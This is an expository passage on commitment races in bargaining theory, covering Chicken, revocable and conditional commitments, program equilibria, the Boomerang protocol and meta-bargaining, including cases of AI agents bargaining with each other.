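In the running example, suppose each driver can try, without penalty, to lock their steering wheel so that they have to Dare. The lock works with probability *q*, and both drivers learn which wheels have locked before they move, so an unlocked driver can still Swerve. If neither wheel locks, they play the mixed equilibrium of the ordinary game. As with the posted letters, being locked is better than being free only if the other driver is less than 2/3 likely to be locked. If the lock works 90% of the time, the drivers therefore try it 74% of the time. Each is again locked with probability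 2/3, so the lock's lower reliability doesn't change the crash rate.

| Chance that the lock works | How often each driver tries it | Crashes | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 47% | 1.33 |
| 90% | 74% | 47% | 1.33 |
| 67% | Always | 47% | 1.33 |
| 50% | Always | 31% | 1.75 |
| 20% | Always | 20% | 2.08 |
| No lock available | | 25% | 2 |

When the lock works less than 2/3 of the time, the drivers are already trying to use it every time and cannot compensate for further failures, so crashes become less frequent. A lock that works only one time in five leaves them slightly better off than having no lock. Usually at most one wheel locks, and when exactly one does, it settles who will Swerve, much as a coin toss would. The lock helps only because the drivers would often crash without it. Ellingsen and Miettinen's bargainers would have split the surplus peacefully without commitments,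 so for them even a weak device only adds risk.

### Attempts that the other side sees first

The drivers and bargainers discussed so far try to commit at the same time. Miettinen's survey describes two papers, Li (2011) and Chung and Wood (2019), in which one side sees the other's attempt before deciding whether to make its own. The first mover then demands less than everything, so that the second has enough to prefer not to risk a collision.

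With *q* = 0.9, a small share is enough to keep the second mover flexible. Suppose A attempts to commit to 94% of the surplus, and B sees this. If B stays flexible, B gets the remaining 6% when A's attempt succeeds and half when it fails, for an expected 0.104. If B attempts to claim everything, B expects 0.100 before costs, so B stays flexible and there is no conflict. A expects about 0.90, against 0.095 when both sides attempted at once. The outcome is very unequal, but it removes an 81% risk of losing everything. B has to see exactly how much A is demanding, but doesn't have to know whether A's attempt has succeeded. According to Miettinen's chapter, even a slightly noisy view of the demand can bring back the conflict.

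Competition among several parties can also discourage extreme demands. Miettinen and Vanberg study negotiations among three or more players whose commitments last for one round. If everyone must agree, there is always an inefficient equilibrium with delays, which get worse as the number of players grows. If the rules allow an agreement that leaves out even one player, every equilibrium is efficient, because the proposer can form a majority without whoever committed to the most aggressive demand. Players in two-player Chicken don't have this option because neither can reach an agreement with someone else.

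### Commitments that wear off

In the 2008 model, two successful commitments destroy the surplus for good. Schelling had criticized an earlier model by John Nash on similar grounds, arguing that even parties who have committed to incompatible positions can usually go on negotiating. Miettinen's chapter describes a 2014 sequel to the 2008 paper that allows them to do so. The bargainers start with incompatible commitments, each of which may lapse at random, and they agree once one of them lapses. Incompatible commitments now delay agreement instead of preventing it, and the expected delay depends on how quickly commitments lapse. When they lapse faster, the terms are also more equal, because a committed side has less time to hold out for a large share.

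Miettinen cites a 1988 study of American labor disputes by Kiefer, who found that a dispute's chance of ending soon was about the same however long it had already lasted. We would expect this if disputes end when a commitment happens to lapse. If they ended because the two sides gradually learned each other's private information, they should become more likely to end over time. But a study of health insurance claims in Britain found that settlement did become more likely the longer a claim had lasted, so random lapses cannot be the whole explanation.

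Commitments that always lapse at a known time can instead shift the bargaining advantage without risking an impasse. In Miettinen and Perea (2015), *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, two players take turns proposing a division, and before each round both can commit to a minimum share for that round only. Attempts always succeed, at a small cost that rises with the share. The proposer has no reason to commit, because the best move is to offer what the responder has committed to and keep the rest. The responder therefore commits to the largest share that the proposer would still rather give than wait for the next round. The players agree immediately, and the responder gains the advantage that the proposer would have had without commitments.

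### Known costs of backing down

*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) assumes that a bargainer can always revoke a commitment, at a cost that both sides know from the start. If their demands are incompatible, the two sides settle on the division that maximizes the product of their gains, after allowing for the costs of backing down. The model has a unique, efficient equilibrium, so the parties avoid an impasse. But a bargainer's share still rises with their own marginal cost of revoking, meaning the extra cost of retreating a little further.

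Muthoo's model avoids an impasse largely because of its rule for incompatible demands. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) replaces that rule with Crawford's second stage, in which each side must stick or accept and both get nothing if both stick. In the simplest version, accepting costs a fixed multiple *k* of the amount by which the two demands exceed the surplus. The players still avoid an impasse in every equilibrium in which they don't randomize.

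Suppose that *k* is 1 for both sides and that A demands 0.8, expecting B to settle for 0.2. B can do better by demanding 0.45. The demands now exceed the surplus by 0.25, so whoever backs down incurs a penalty of 0.25. Backing down would give B 0.2 minus the penalty, which is worse than an impasse, but would give A 0.55 minus the penalty, which is better than one. A therefore gives way and B gets 0.45. A's large demand backfired because it left B so little that B could easily make backing down worse for itself than an impasse.

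Now suppose A had demanded only 0.6. To make retreat worse than an impasse, B would have to demand more than 0.8. But backing down would then give A less than 0.2 and carry a penalty of more than 0.4, so A would hold firm too, and B would get nothing. A's milder demand leaves B with more to lose from an impasse, which makes it harder for B to become committed. A smaller increase in B's demand would leave both sides willing to back down if the other held firm. The original agreement would then survive only if both expected the side that raised its demand to give way, and the payoffs alone don't guarantee that they would expect this.

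With *k* = 1, any division that gives each side between a third and two thirds can be an equilibrium. At *k* = 10 the range narrows to between about 48% and 52%. As the cost of retreat rises, Dutta's bargainers are pushed towards one particular agreement, whereas Ellingsen and Miettinen's become more likely to clash as their commitments become more reliable. Part of the reason is that Dutta's bargainers must each name a demand and can do so at no cost. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, bargainers can stay flexible, and one who would settle for half has no reason to bear the cost of committing to it, so only those who want more than half commit.

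Bargaining can be wasteful even when the costs of backing down are known. Miettinen's chapter describes a model by Leventoğlu and Tarar in which the parties may still take incompatible positions, depending on how similar the parties are. They then agree immediately but incur the costs of backing down. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023) extends the earlier game to an unlimited number of rounds. In some equilibria of the extended game, the parties begin with extreme demands and soften them over time. These equilibria disappear if the parties would abandon any plan for the future once both preferred another, as people who know each other well might do, and the parties then agree in the first round.

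### Failure by chance or by choice

The models above differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell why only some lead to conflict. Dutta's 2011 paper helps to separate the causes. In its model, the costs of backing down are uncertain when the parties make their demands, as in Crawford's model, but both sides learn them before deciding whether to concede. Dutta gives the example of the campaigner Anna Hazare, who in 2011 demanded an anti-corruption law from the Indian government. At first it was unclear whom the public would support. Polls and rallies then showed that Hazare would lose far more by backing down than the government would, and the government gave way.

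Learning the costs at this later stage isn't enough to prevent conflict. If the cost is always either zero or larger than the whole surplus, an impasse is still possible in equilibrium, even when both sides face the same cost. But if intermediate costs are possible and each side observes the costs with a very small error, two sides facing the same cost never reach an impasse. The same is true of sides with independent costs if those costs tend to be high enough.

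When the cost of backing down is intermediate, the size of a demand can affect whether the other side concedes. With an all-or-nothing cost, a bargainer who is free to back down can do so however much the other demands, and one who is stuck cannot back down even when the gap is small. In the equilibria with an impasse, the chance of concession is taken as fixed. Ellingsen and Miettinen assume this directly, so an attempt to claim everything is exactly as likely to succeed as an attempt to claim 60%. If bargainers instead weigh the cost of retreating against what they would receive, a greedier demand makes the other side more likely to hold firm. Each side then has a reason for restraint that is missing when commitments fail by chance.

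A weak commitment is therefore safer if the bargainer who made it decides when to abandon it, and safer still if both sides know beforehand how much that bargainer would lose by doing so. They can then work out which demands would be too high. They can't do this if the way out is a loophole that may or may not appear. A bargainer might still prefer such a loophole, because a rival who knows exactly when someone will retreat can plan around it.

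### When today's agreement sets tomorrow's terms

Repeated bargaining may give people another reason to moderate their demands. In the one-period version of *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, only claims to the whole surplus remained, but the paper also considers players who divide a new surplus in every period. If both stay flexible, they divide it as they did the last time they avoided conflict.

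*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* proves that if players are patient and the cost of committing is low, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period. A player who is flexible while the other claims everything loses that period's surplus. Their customary share also falls to zero, and they can expect nothing from then on. Players therefore commit to half, despite the cost of each attempt, so that a rival who tries to claim everything will almost always face that commitment.

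Suppose that players value next period's payoff at 99% of this period's, that committing lowers a player's payoff by 0.01, and that half the surplus is worth 0.6 to a player who values the whole at 1. Starting from an even division, each player commits to half about 98.5% of the time, claims the whole surplus less than once in 5,000 periods, and otherwise stays flexible. The arrangement depends on these rare claims. Without them, a player could avoid the 0.01 loss by staying flexible, and the other would soon have a reason to exploit that flexibility.

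The theorem shows that such equilibria exist, but not that players would reach one. Repetition alone does not produce them. If something other than the players' own past agreements determines the status quo, they never commit to less than everything, however many periods lie ahead. The players must also care a great deal about future bargains, so the argument has little application to the single high-stakes encounters that worried Kokotajlo.

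## Conditional commitments that yield to a firm opponent

The commitments in the last section could be undone by chance or by accepting a penalty. A driver could instead write an exception into the commitment: "I will Dare, unless I verify that you are already bound to Dare, in which case I will Swerve." An opponent who sees this and has made no commitment will Swerve, so the driver gets 4, the same as from throwing out the steering wheel. Against an opponent who has already thrown out theirs, the driver gets 1 instead of 0. The rule causes difficulty when the opponent has adopted it too.

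### Two copies of the rule

Suppose A and B each commit to Dare unless the other is bound to Dare. A checks whether B is bound and finds that B isn't, because B's commitment contains an exception, so A Dares. B runs the same check on A, gets the same result and Dares too. They crash, although either would have yielded to an opponent who was bound to Dare.

Making the rule depend on the other driver's move doesn't help. If both drivers commit to "Dare if you Swerve, and Swerve if you Dare", then A Daring and B Swerving fits both rules, but so does the reverse, so the rules don't determine what happens. If B's rule is instead to do whatever A does, no outcome fits both rules. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, call such cases disagreements. In their basic model, a disagreement gives both players the worst payoff in the game, which in Chicken means a crash.

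Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. They solve this by letting each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. If each shop promised to undercut the other's *posted* price by $50, both would charge $450.

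The driver's original rule already has this form because it depends on what the other driver is bound to do. Its outcome is therefore well defined, but it is a crash. To avoid the crash, the rule needs another clause: "If your commitment is like mine, I will Swerve."

### The same game again

With this clause added, a driver can choose between a firm commitment to Dare and a yielding one. The payoffs are:

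| | B's commitment is firm | B's commitment yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A's commitment is firm** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A's commitment yields** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Choosing between a firm and a yielding commitment is the same as playing the original game of Chicken. A driver with a yielding commitment Swerves for a firm opponent because of the exception, and for another yielding one because of the new clause. Yielding is therefore the same as Swerving against anyone who has made either commitment. The drivers still have to settle who gives way, but they now do so when they choose their commitments. As in the original game, being firm is better only if the other driver is less than 50% likely to be firm.

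Even so, the yielding commitment is better than making no commitment. Both earn 1 against a firm opponent, but the yielding commitment earns 3 instead of 1 against a yielding opponent, and 4 instead of 2 against an uncommitted one. When the drivers bargained by post, they could only commit firmly or stay uncommitted, and they crashed 47% of the time. Adding the yielding commitment as an option lowers this to 25%, the same rate as if nobody could commit.

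A commitment that yields to a firm opponent also gives the other side a reason to be firm. DiGiovanni (2026) raises this objection in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for research at the Center on Long-Term Risk. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each learns of the other's lock only after a delay, so both may lock in the demand. To avoid this, each could commit to demanding 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But each might expect the other to exploit this exception by making a high demand, and so keep its own commitment unconditional.

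The problem can be worse with a divisible resource than in Chicken. Suppose A demands 60%, and B thinks this demand contains the exception with probability *y* and is otherwise firm. B can demand 40% and be sure of getting it. Demanding 60% yields an expected 60*y*, and demanding 90% yields 90*y*. The 90% demand is always better than the 60% one, and better than the safe demand once *y* is above 4/9. A's exception applies to any incompatible demand, however large, so it gives B no reason to moderate a demand that already exceeds 40%.

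This objection applies only if B's demand depends on whether B expects A to yield. If B would have locked in the same demand anyway, yielding saves A from a crash without encouraging the demand. But B can exploit A's exception just by predicting it, even without seeing it, as in Kokotajlo's account of what it means to go first.

### Programs that read each other

A rule that treats "commitments like mine" differently needs a way to recognise them. Game theorists study this using program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before outputting a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

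In 1984, the economist Preston McAfee proposed a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, developed a general theory from the same idea. The idea relies on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, which Tennenholtz credits to John von Neumann.

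The drivers' game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if a crash gives each driver 1 and Swerving alone gives 0. If both drivers in this version submit the matching program, "Swerve if our programs are identical, otherwise Dare", both Swerve and get 3. If one submits anything else, the other's program Dares, and the one who switched gets at most 1. So neither has a reason to switch, even though they play only once.

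The same pair of programs is an equilibrium in Chicken, since a driver who switches still gets at most 1. But like the conditional commitment in the first section, the program crashes into an opponent who stays firm regardless. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. With the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, hiring the flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does. This fails with Chicken's payoffs, because a spouse facing a tough lawyer would do better to hire no lawyer and give way.

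Matching programs are also fragile. If two drivers both submit one but one copy has an extra space, the programs won't match and both will Dare. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more robust approach, in which programs cooperate if they can prove that the other will reciprocate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two suitably written programs will each find the proof they need, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

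*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies another approach, in which programs simulate each other and treat any two opponents the same if they act the same. A simple version for Chicken would Swerve with some small probability and otherwise do whatever the opponent's program does against it. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, and both Swerve even if they are written differently. Against a firm opponent, however, such a program almost always crashes because it copies the opponent's refusal to Swerve.

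A yielding program could test whether its opponent is firm by simulating it against a program that always Dares. An opponent that Dares even then is firm. But this test can't distinguish a program that has the clause about its own kind from one that lacks it, because both Swerve against a program that always Dares. A program without the clause would then Dare against one that has it, and get 4 while the other gets 1. The clause should therefore apply only to opponents that will Swerve in return. The programmer must still decide what to do about an opponent that won't, because Swerving rewards it and Daring may cause a crash.

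### The commitment folk theorem

If players can make sufficiently rich conditional commitments, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium. The commitment folk theorem, which Kalai and colleagues proved, applies to every two-player game with a finite number of moves. For each such game they construct a set of commitments that can sustain any pair of payoffs meeting two conditions:

- The pair is *feasible*, meaning that some lottery over the outcomes of the game would produce it on average.
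- It is *individually rational*, meaning that each player gets at least as much as they could secure if the other were trying to hold their payoff down.

The commitments are voluntary, so either player can decline to make one and simply choose a move.

In the running example, the worst A can do to B is Dare, and B can then get 1 by Swerving. The drivers can therefore sustain every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each of them at least 1. This includes 3, 3 as well as 4, 1 and 1, 4, and compromises between them such as 3.5, 2. It even includes 1, 1, which the drivers could reach by crashing two times out of three and both Swerving the rest of the time.

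The proof uses commitments with three parts: a plan for what both players will do, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. Suppose both drivers name the plan with expected payoffs of 3.5 for A and 2 for B. They both Swerve if a random number is below 0.5, and otherwise A Dares and B Swerves. They generate the random number by adding the numbers they submitted and keeping only the fractional part. If they submitted 0.7 and 0.6, which add to 1.3, the result is 0.3, so both Swerve. A driver who picks a number at random makes the result random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the lottery.

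If the drivers name different plans, both Dare, which is their fallback move. A driver who abandons the expected plan therefore faces an opponent who Dares, and gets at most 1.

A program can therefore protect the outcome 3, 3 by Swerving for those who cooperate and Daring against those who try to exploit it. This seems to answer DiGiovanni's objection, since a driver would no longer gain by making a high demand. But the same threat to Dare can also protect the outcome 4, 1 from a driver who would prefer equal treatment. The threat can enforce either outcome once both drivers expect it, but it doesn't determine which one they expect.

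Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a lot of coordination. They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an office full of possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two would probably agree on a contract if they could talk first, even if nothing they said was binding. That may be true of many sales, but the drivers already know which plans are available and disagree about which is best. If they talked, each could argue for a favourite and might still refuse to drop it.

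A different fallback would rule out some of these plans. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that most conditional commitment devices in society take effect only when several parties consent, as contracts do. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* studies a device of this kind for AI agents. Each agent proposes an action, and then each decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If all commit, they must carry it out; otherwise, they all choose their actions freely. The agents don't have to reveal their code, and nobody is bound to punish a refusal.

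Suppose both drivers in Chicken expect that if either declines, they will play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 2 to each. Neither will then accept a plan that gives them only 1 or 0, so both Swerving is the only one of the four possible outcomes that both would accept. However, a driver who is more optimistic about playing without a commitment may refuse even this. If A thinks B is less than 25% likely to Dare after a refusal, A expects more than 3 from Daring and will decline.

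### When each side expects the other to yield

The folk theorem describes Nash equilibria, but players who have never dealt with each other may guess wrong about what the other will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) therefore uses a weaker concept, subjective equilibrium. It requires only that each player's program be best given that player's own beliefs, which may be mistaken.

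In the Scheduling Game, for example, two people have AI assistants negotiate the time of a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot. The first person prefers Slot 1 and the second prefers Slot 2, but both would rather meet at any time than not meet.

| | Second chooses Slot 1 | Second chooses Slot 2 | Second chooses Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First chooses Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
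| **First chooses Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first person suspects that the second will submit a yielding program: "Choose Slot 1 if the other program is 'always Slot 1'; otherwise choose Slot 2." This is the drivers' original rule, without the clause for meeting the same kind of rule. It would be a sensible program because it takes advantage of opponents who give way and avoids a clash with firm ones. But the best reply to it is "always Slot 1", which gives the first person 3. The second person reasons the same way and submits "always Slot 2". The assistants choose different slots, so no meeting takes place and both people get 0.

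It doesn't take much confidence in the other side's flexibility to produce this result. Suppose the first person thinks the second will submit the yielding program with probability *y*, and "always Slot 2" otherwise. The first person then expects:

- 3*y* from "always Slot 1"
- 1 from "always Slot 2", which leads to a meeting in Slot 2 against either program
- 1 − *y* from a yielding program of their own, since two yielding programs would clash

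Being firm is therefore best when *y* is above 1/3. The case for firmness gets stronger as yielding seems more sensible for the other side.

In this example, each program could read the other perfectly, which real agents may not be able to do. Both people had considered programs that would have prevented the clash. By the time the programs interacted, however, each contained a single unconditional instruction, so reading the other did not change what it did. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate when their original choices clash, a remedy covered in a later section.

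### When yielding works

A yielding commitment is a good choice if the other side is probably firm already and would have been firm anyway. But yielding does nothing to deter firmness, so a driver in this position may get a payoff of 1 against one aggressive opponent after another.

Yielding can also be stable if making a firm commitment lowers a driver's payoff enough. When the other driver yields, being firm earns 4 instead of 3. If making the commitment takes away more than one point, a driver does better by yielding whatever the other driver does, so both can yield without inviting exploitation. A reliable way to bind oneself with little loss of payoff removes this protection.

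Yielding drivers can also benefit from others who resist. Suppose a share *m* of drivers Swerve for anyone with a yielding commitment and Dare against anyone with a firm one, while the rest Swerve for everybody. A firm driver then averages 4(1 − *m*), and a yielding driver always gets 3, so a firm driver does better only if fewer than a quarter of drivers are resisters. The threshold was higher in the earlier calculation, at two fifths, because the alternative to firmness was to stay uncommitted, which earned 3 against a resister but only 2 against anyone else.

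But resisting still loses a driver a point whenever a firm driver turns up. Each driver would rather yield and leave the resisting to others, and if enough do, the share of resisters will drop below a quarter and firmness will be advantageous again.

The risk of a clash disappears if something outside the drivers' control determines which of them will be firm and both go along with it. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which two people are looking for a treasure. It is at one of their homes or at a third place, and both people must be there to dig it up. Each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. They can't talk, but each can choose a stubborn or a flexible device. The stubborn device keeps its owner at home. The flexible one sends its owner to the other person's home if that person chose the stubborn device, and to the third place if both chose the flexible one.

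If each person chooses the stubborn device only when the treasure is at their own home, they always find it. There is only one treasure, so they are never both stubborn. Neither has a reason to be stubborn when the treasure is elsewhere, because they would then dig in the wrong place. Without the devices, they could find it at most two times out of three.

In Chicken, each driver always wants to be the firm one, so private information can't settle who is firm unless the other driver can check it. They could agree that whoever committed first gets to be firm, which would work whenever both could verify the order. But this rule would also reward committing as early as possible.

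## Tentative commitments and commitments to a procedure

Under a rule that the first driver to commit stays firm, both drivers may become bound before either learns of the other's commitment, as can happen when they commit by post, and the rule then fails. The Boomerang protocol deals with this by making every commitment tentative at first, so the slower driver can still withdraw. Agents can also postpone binding demands by committing early to a procedure for settling them, such as a bargaining rule they will apply once they know more.

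### The rules of the Boomerang protocol

The protocol needs a shared mechanism that records when each party commits and enforces the result. This could be a powerful international body or a blockchain such as Ethereum, which is a ledger that many computers maintain together. The protocol's name comes from a steering wheel that flies back to the driver who threw it out, giving them a last chance to catch it.

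Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period and can become binding only when that period ends, at its "freeze time". A driver who committed without seeing the other's commitment can use this period to learn of it. Nobody can shorten the period, because if drivers could, they would race to end it.

Before the freeze time, each driver decides whether to keep the commitment or withdraw it, and sends the mechanism a *hash* of the decision. A hash is a string of characters computed from a message. It doesn't reveal the message, but anyone who sees the message later can check that it matches the hash. The other driver could otherwise work out the decision by hashing each of the few likely ones, so the sender first adds random characters, called salt. Drivers reveal their decisions after the freeze time, and the mechanism rejects a commitment if the decision doesn't match the hash.

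The secrecy prevents a race to announce a final decision. If Bob could prove early that he was going to Dare, Alice would have to withdraw. To stop him from telling her, the protocol lets anyone who knows a decision before the freeze time cancel the commitment. Sending a hash very early might also hint that a driver intends to stand firm, so drivers may have to wait until part of the period has passed to send one.

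Under the next rule, a driver's decision may depend on another driver's only if the other's freeze time comes first. This prevents a crash when two drivers have each committed to Dare unless the other is bound, because only the driver who committed later can make that exception.

### An example

In the protocol's version of Chicken, a crash is worth −100 to each driver. A driver who Swerves hits a shrubbery and ruins the car's paint, which is worth −20. Daring while the other Swerves is worth 10. The drivers have three minutes before they meet, and commitments are tentative for one minute.

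| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice publishes a commitment to Dare, with a freeze time of 1:01. |
| 0:02 | Bob hasn't seen it yet and publishes his own, with a freeze time of 1:02. |
| 0:53 | Bob sends a hash of his decision, which is to withdraw if Alice doesn't. |
| 0:55 | Alice sends a hash of hers, which is not to withdraw. |
| 1:04 | Bob reveals his decision. |
| 1:07 | Alice reveals hers. The mechanism binds her to Dare and withdraws Bob's commitment, so he Swerves. |

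Alice gets 10 and Bob gets −20. If their commitments had been binding from the start, both would have got −100.

Bob could instead have decided to Dare regardless, hoping to scare Alice into withdrawing her commitment. But she can't see his decision before making hers. If she keeps her commitment, his conditional decision gives him −20 instead of −100. If she withdraws, he Dares either way and gets 10. The conditional decision is therefore never worse for Bob in a single game, and Alice can keep her commitment if she expects him to see this. Withdrawing would be better for her only if she thought he was more than 27% likely to Dare regardless.

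In repeated games, a driver might Dare regardless to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Anonymity would prevent this, but it would also remove the benefits of a good reputation. If the mechanism erased only the identities of ruthless drivers, others would become suspicious of anyone with a new identity.

In a game this simple, the drivers could avoid the crash by committing to "If I came second, I Swerve." In more complicated disputes, the parties may not know beforehand what others could commit to, or may not immediately see that two commitments conflict. The tentative period gives them time to work this out.

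It also gives them time to find something better. At 0:37, Bob realises that they could both stop if he declares Alice the tougher driver and gives her one point. He would then get −1 instead of −20, and she would get 11 instead of 10. But Alice would have to withdraw her commitment to Dare, and Bob might then go back on the deal. She can't make her withdrawal depend on his promise, because the promise's freeze time, 1:37, is later than hers.

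A further rule lets Bob give Alice permission to withdraw. She then does so on the condition that he keeps his promise, and both stop. Alice may refuse the permission, since being unable to respond to Bob makes her commitment more credible, so she could keep refusing in the hope of a better offer until time runs out. The protocol may therefore need a deadline for offers and a minimum wait before refusing one, so that both sides know which offer is the last. It also needs a way to prevent circular chains of permissions, and the simplest restrictions may not be enough.

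### What the protocol requires

The protocol doesn't work if drivers can easily bind themselves elsewhere. If Alice has published first, she has little reason to do this, but Bob has a reason to. Suppose that at 0:30 he throws his real steering wheel out of the window while she is watching. Alice can still withdraw and get −20 instead of −100, so she does, and Bob gets 10. The delay protects drivers from each other's hasty commitments within the protocol, but it also lets someone who commits outside it take advantage of their ability to withdraw. If Alice's commitment had been binding and Bob had known about it, he would have gained nothing by throwing out the wheel.

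Commitments made through the mechanism must therefore be easier to make or more credible than those made elsewhere. This might happen if everyone used the mechanism because everyone else did. Users could also penalise outside commitments, but each would rather leave that burden to others. The mechanism itself also has a loophole. A driver could announce a decision publicly and have a trusted proxy add the salt and submit the hash. As long as the proxy keeps the salt secret, nobody can cancel the commitment, but the other driver has good reason to believe the announcement.

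The parties also have to adopt the protocol before any of them has made a binding commitment elsewhere. In the running example, the driver who publishes first gets 4 and the other gets 1. A driver with an even chance of being first expects 2.5, the same as from a coin toss, and a driver with a one in five chance expects 1.6. Either is more than the 4/3 a driver expects when both can commit by post. But a driver who can already make a visible binding commitment before the other can respond gets 4 without the protocol and has no reason to join. The parties are more likely to agree to the protocol while they don't know who will have the advantage.

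Agents still race to publish first, because the order of publication determines who can stay firm. Bob's one-second delay makes a difference of 30 points to him. The protocol is designed to have this one race at the start and make speed irrelevant afterwards. A hasty commitment is also less dangerous than in Kokotajlo's race, since an agent can withdraw it after thinking further. But an agent that replaces its demand with a more sensible one loses its place in the order, so it has a reason to keep a bad demand.

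### Committing to a procedure

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested that agents could commit early to a procedure, without fixing their demands before they know enough. When they met, they would agree on a model of their situation using what they knew by then, and apply a specified bargaining rule to it.

Kokotajlo thought this might be a reasonable commitment but had questions about the details. It would have to work with agents whose procedures were somewhat different, and some otherwise cooperative agents might not want to agree on a model at all. Kokotajlo also wanted a stronger reason to think it was safe, having seen other commitments that looked good turn out to be dangerous.

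The reader then suggested an exception for cases where the other side's arguments convinced a trusted "deliberation module". Kokotajlo liked the idea, provided the module reasoned about universal principles and natural points of agreement rather than about which answer would have the best consequences for its owner. Otherwise it could be bullied like any other consequentialist. Neither of them knew how to build such a module.

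*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) works out how agents might agree on a model when each has a reason to exaggerate. In its version of Chicken, two AI agents each make a noisy estimate of the payoffs. By default, each agent calculates which driver should Dare to produce the largest total payoff, then plays its part in that outcome. Their estimates often disagree, so both Dare a quarter of the time. If the agents instead report their estimates to each other and act on the average, they avoid a crash because both are using the same numbers.

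However, neither agent can check the other's report, and each would gain by distorting its own. To discourage this, an agent refuses to continue if the two reports are too far apart, and both return to their default behavior. Honest agents will therefore sometimes fail to agree on a model. In some of these cases, each agent's estimate strongly favors itself, so both Dare and crash. Clifton also warns that a shared model can be wrong. For example, agents who underestimate the risk of a false alarm might put nuclear weapons on sensitive triggers, believing the weapons will almost certainly never be used.

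### Disagreement about the procedure

Even with a shared model, agents may disagree about which bargaining rule to apply. In *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems go to war over fairness, each defending a standard rule. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Impartial rules can exclude some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues give an example in which the players can get either (15, 10) or (1, 11). No impartial rule would choose (1, 11), which has a lower total and leaves one player with almost nothing. But the rules can disagree about less extreme cases. In another of their games, (4, 1) has the larger total and (2, 2) is better for the worse-off player. Maximizing the product of the payoffs selects a coin toss between the two, which gives one player 3 and the other 1.5 on average. If one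 player insists on (4, 1) and the other on (2, 2), both get nothing. The players prefer different rules, so they also have to bargain over which rule to use.

Players may find it easier to agree on a rule early, before they know which position they will be in. In this game, a player with an even chance of being in either position expects 2.5 from maximizing the total and 2 from protecting the worse-off player, so both would prefer to maximize the total. But this reasoning won't persuade an agent that already expects to be in the weaker position, or one that values equality for its own sake. Players can have a similar dispute over which model to use. If several models are reasonable and one slightly favors A, A has a reason to commit to it before B proposes another.

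Economists study disputes of this kind in meta-bargaining theory, where each player names a bargaining rule and a further mechanism settles any conflict between the rules. In van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), the mechanism removes any outcome that gives a player more than their own rule would, applies both rules to the remaining outcomes, and repeats. The Nash solution is then the only rule that both players can name in equilibrium whatever they are bargaining over.

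This works only if the players accept the mechanism, and they might disagree about that too. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* identifies undesirable properties in both van Damme's mechanism and a rival one by Chun. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's mechanism can produce Pareto-inefficient outcomes, and proposed a modified version.

Stastny and colleagues suggest making agents "norm-adaptive", or able to follow different norms in different circumstances. Two such agents can look for a rule that both accept. But if one player would accept either (4, 1) or (2, 2), while the other accepts only their own favorite, the inflexible player gets their way, as a firm driver does against a yielding one. Agents that accept more rules can cooperate with more kinds of opponents, but are easier to exploit.

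### When the other side doesn't wait

An opponent can also exploit the time an agent takes to settle on a demand. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that make partial commitments early and choose their full bargaining policy later. For example, a developer could put strong norms of impartial bargaining into a document that specifies how its AI should behave and that outsiders can audit.

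While Alice is still developing her policy, Bob might commit to a high demand, hoping she will adapt to it. She could try to discourage this by refusing to learn about his commitments until she is ready, but if Bob does the same, they may make incompatible commitments.

Bob might instead wait to see what Alice has committed to, but DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains how she could penalise him for looking. Suppose that Alice's bargaining program is on a trusted server where Bob can read it before choosing his own. Someone who looks first probably intends to adapt to what they find, so Alice has a reason to write a program that demands more if Bob has looked. If she can't do that, she can watch for him to access the server and then commit to a high demand. Looking removes the risk of conflict for Bob but is likely to get him a worse deal, so he may prefer to commit without looking.

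The running example shows how strong this temptation can be. Suppose that two drivers who both wait will toss a coin, which is worth 2.5 to each. If the other driver has committed to Dare with probability *r* and is otherwise waiting, then:

- waiting yields *r* + 2.5(1 − *r*), or 2.5 − 1.5*r*
- committing to Dare without looking yields 4(1 − *r*), or 4 − 4*r*

Waiting is better only if *r* is above 3/5. The more confident a driver is that the other will wait, the more they gain by not waiting themselves.

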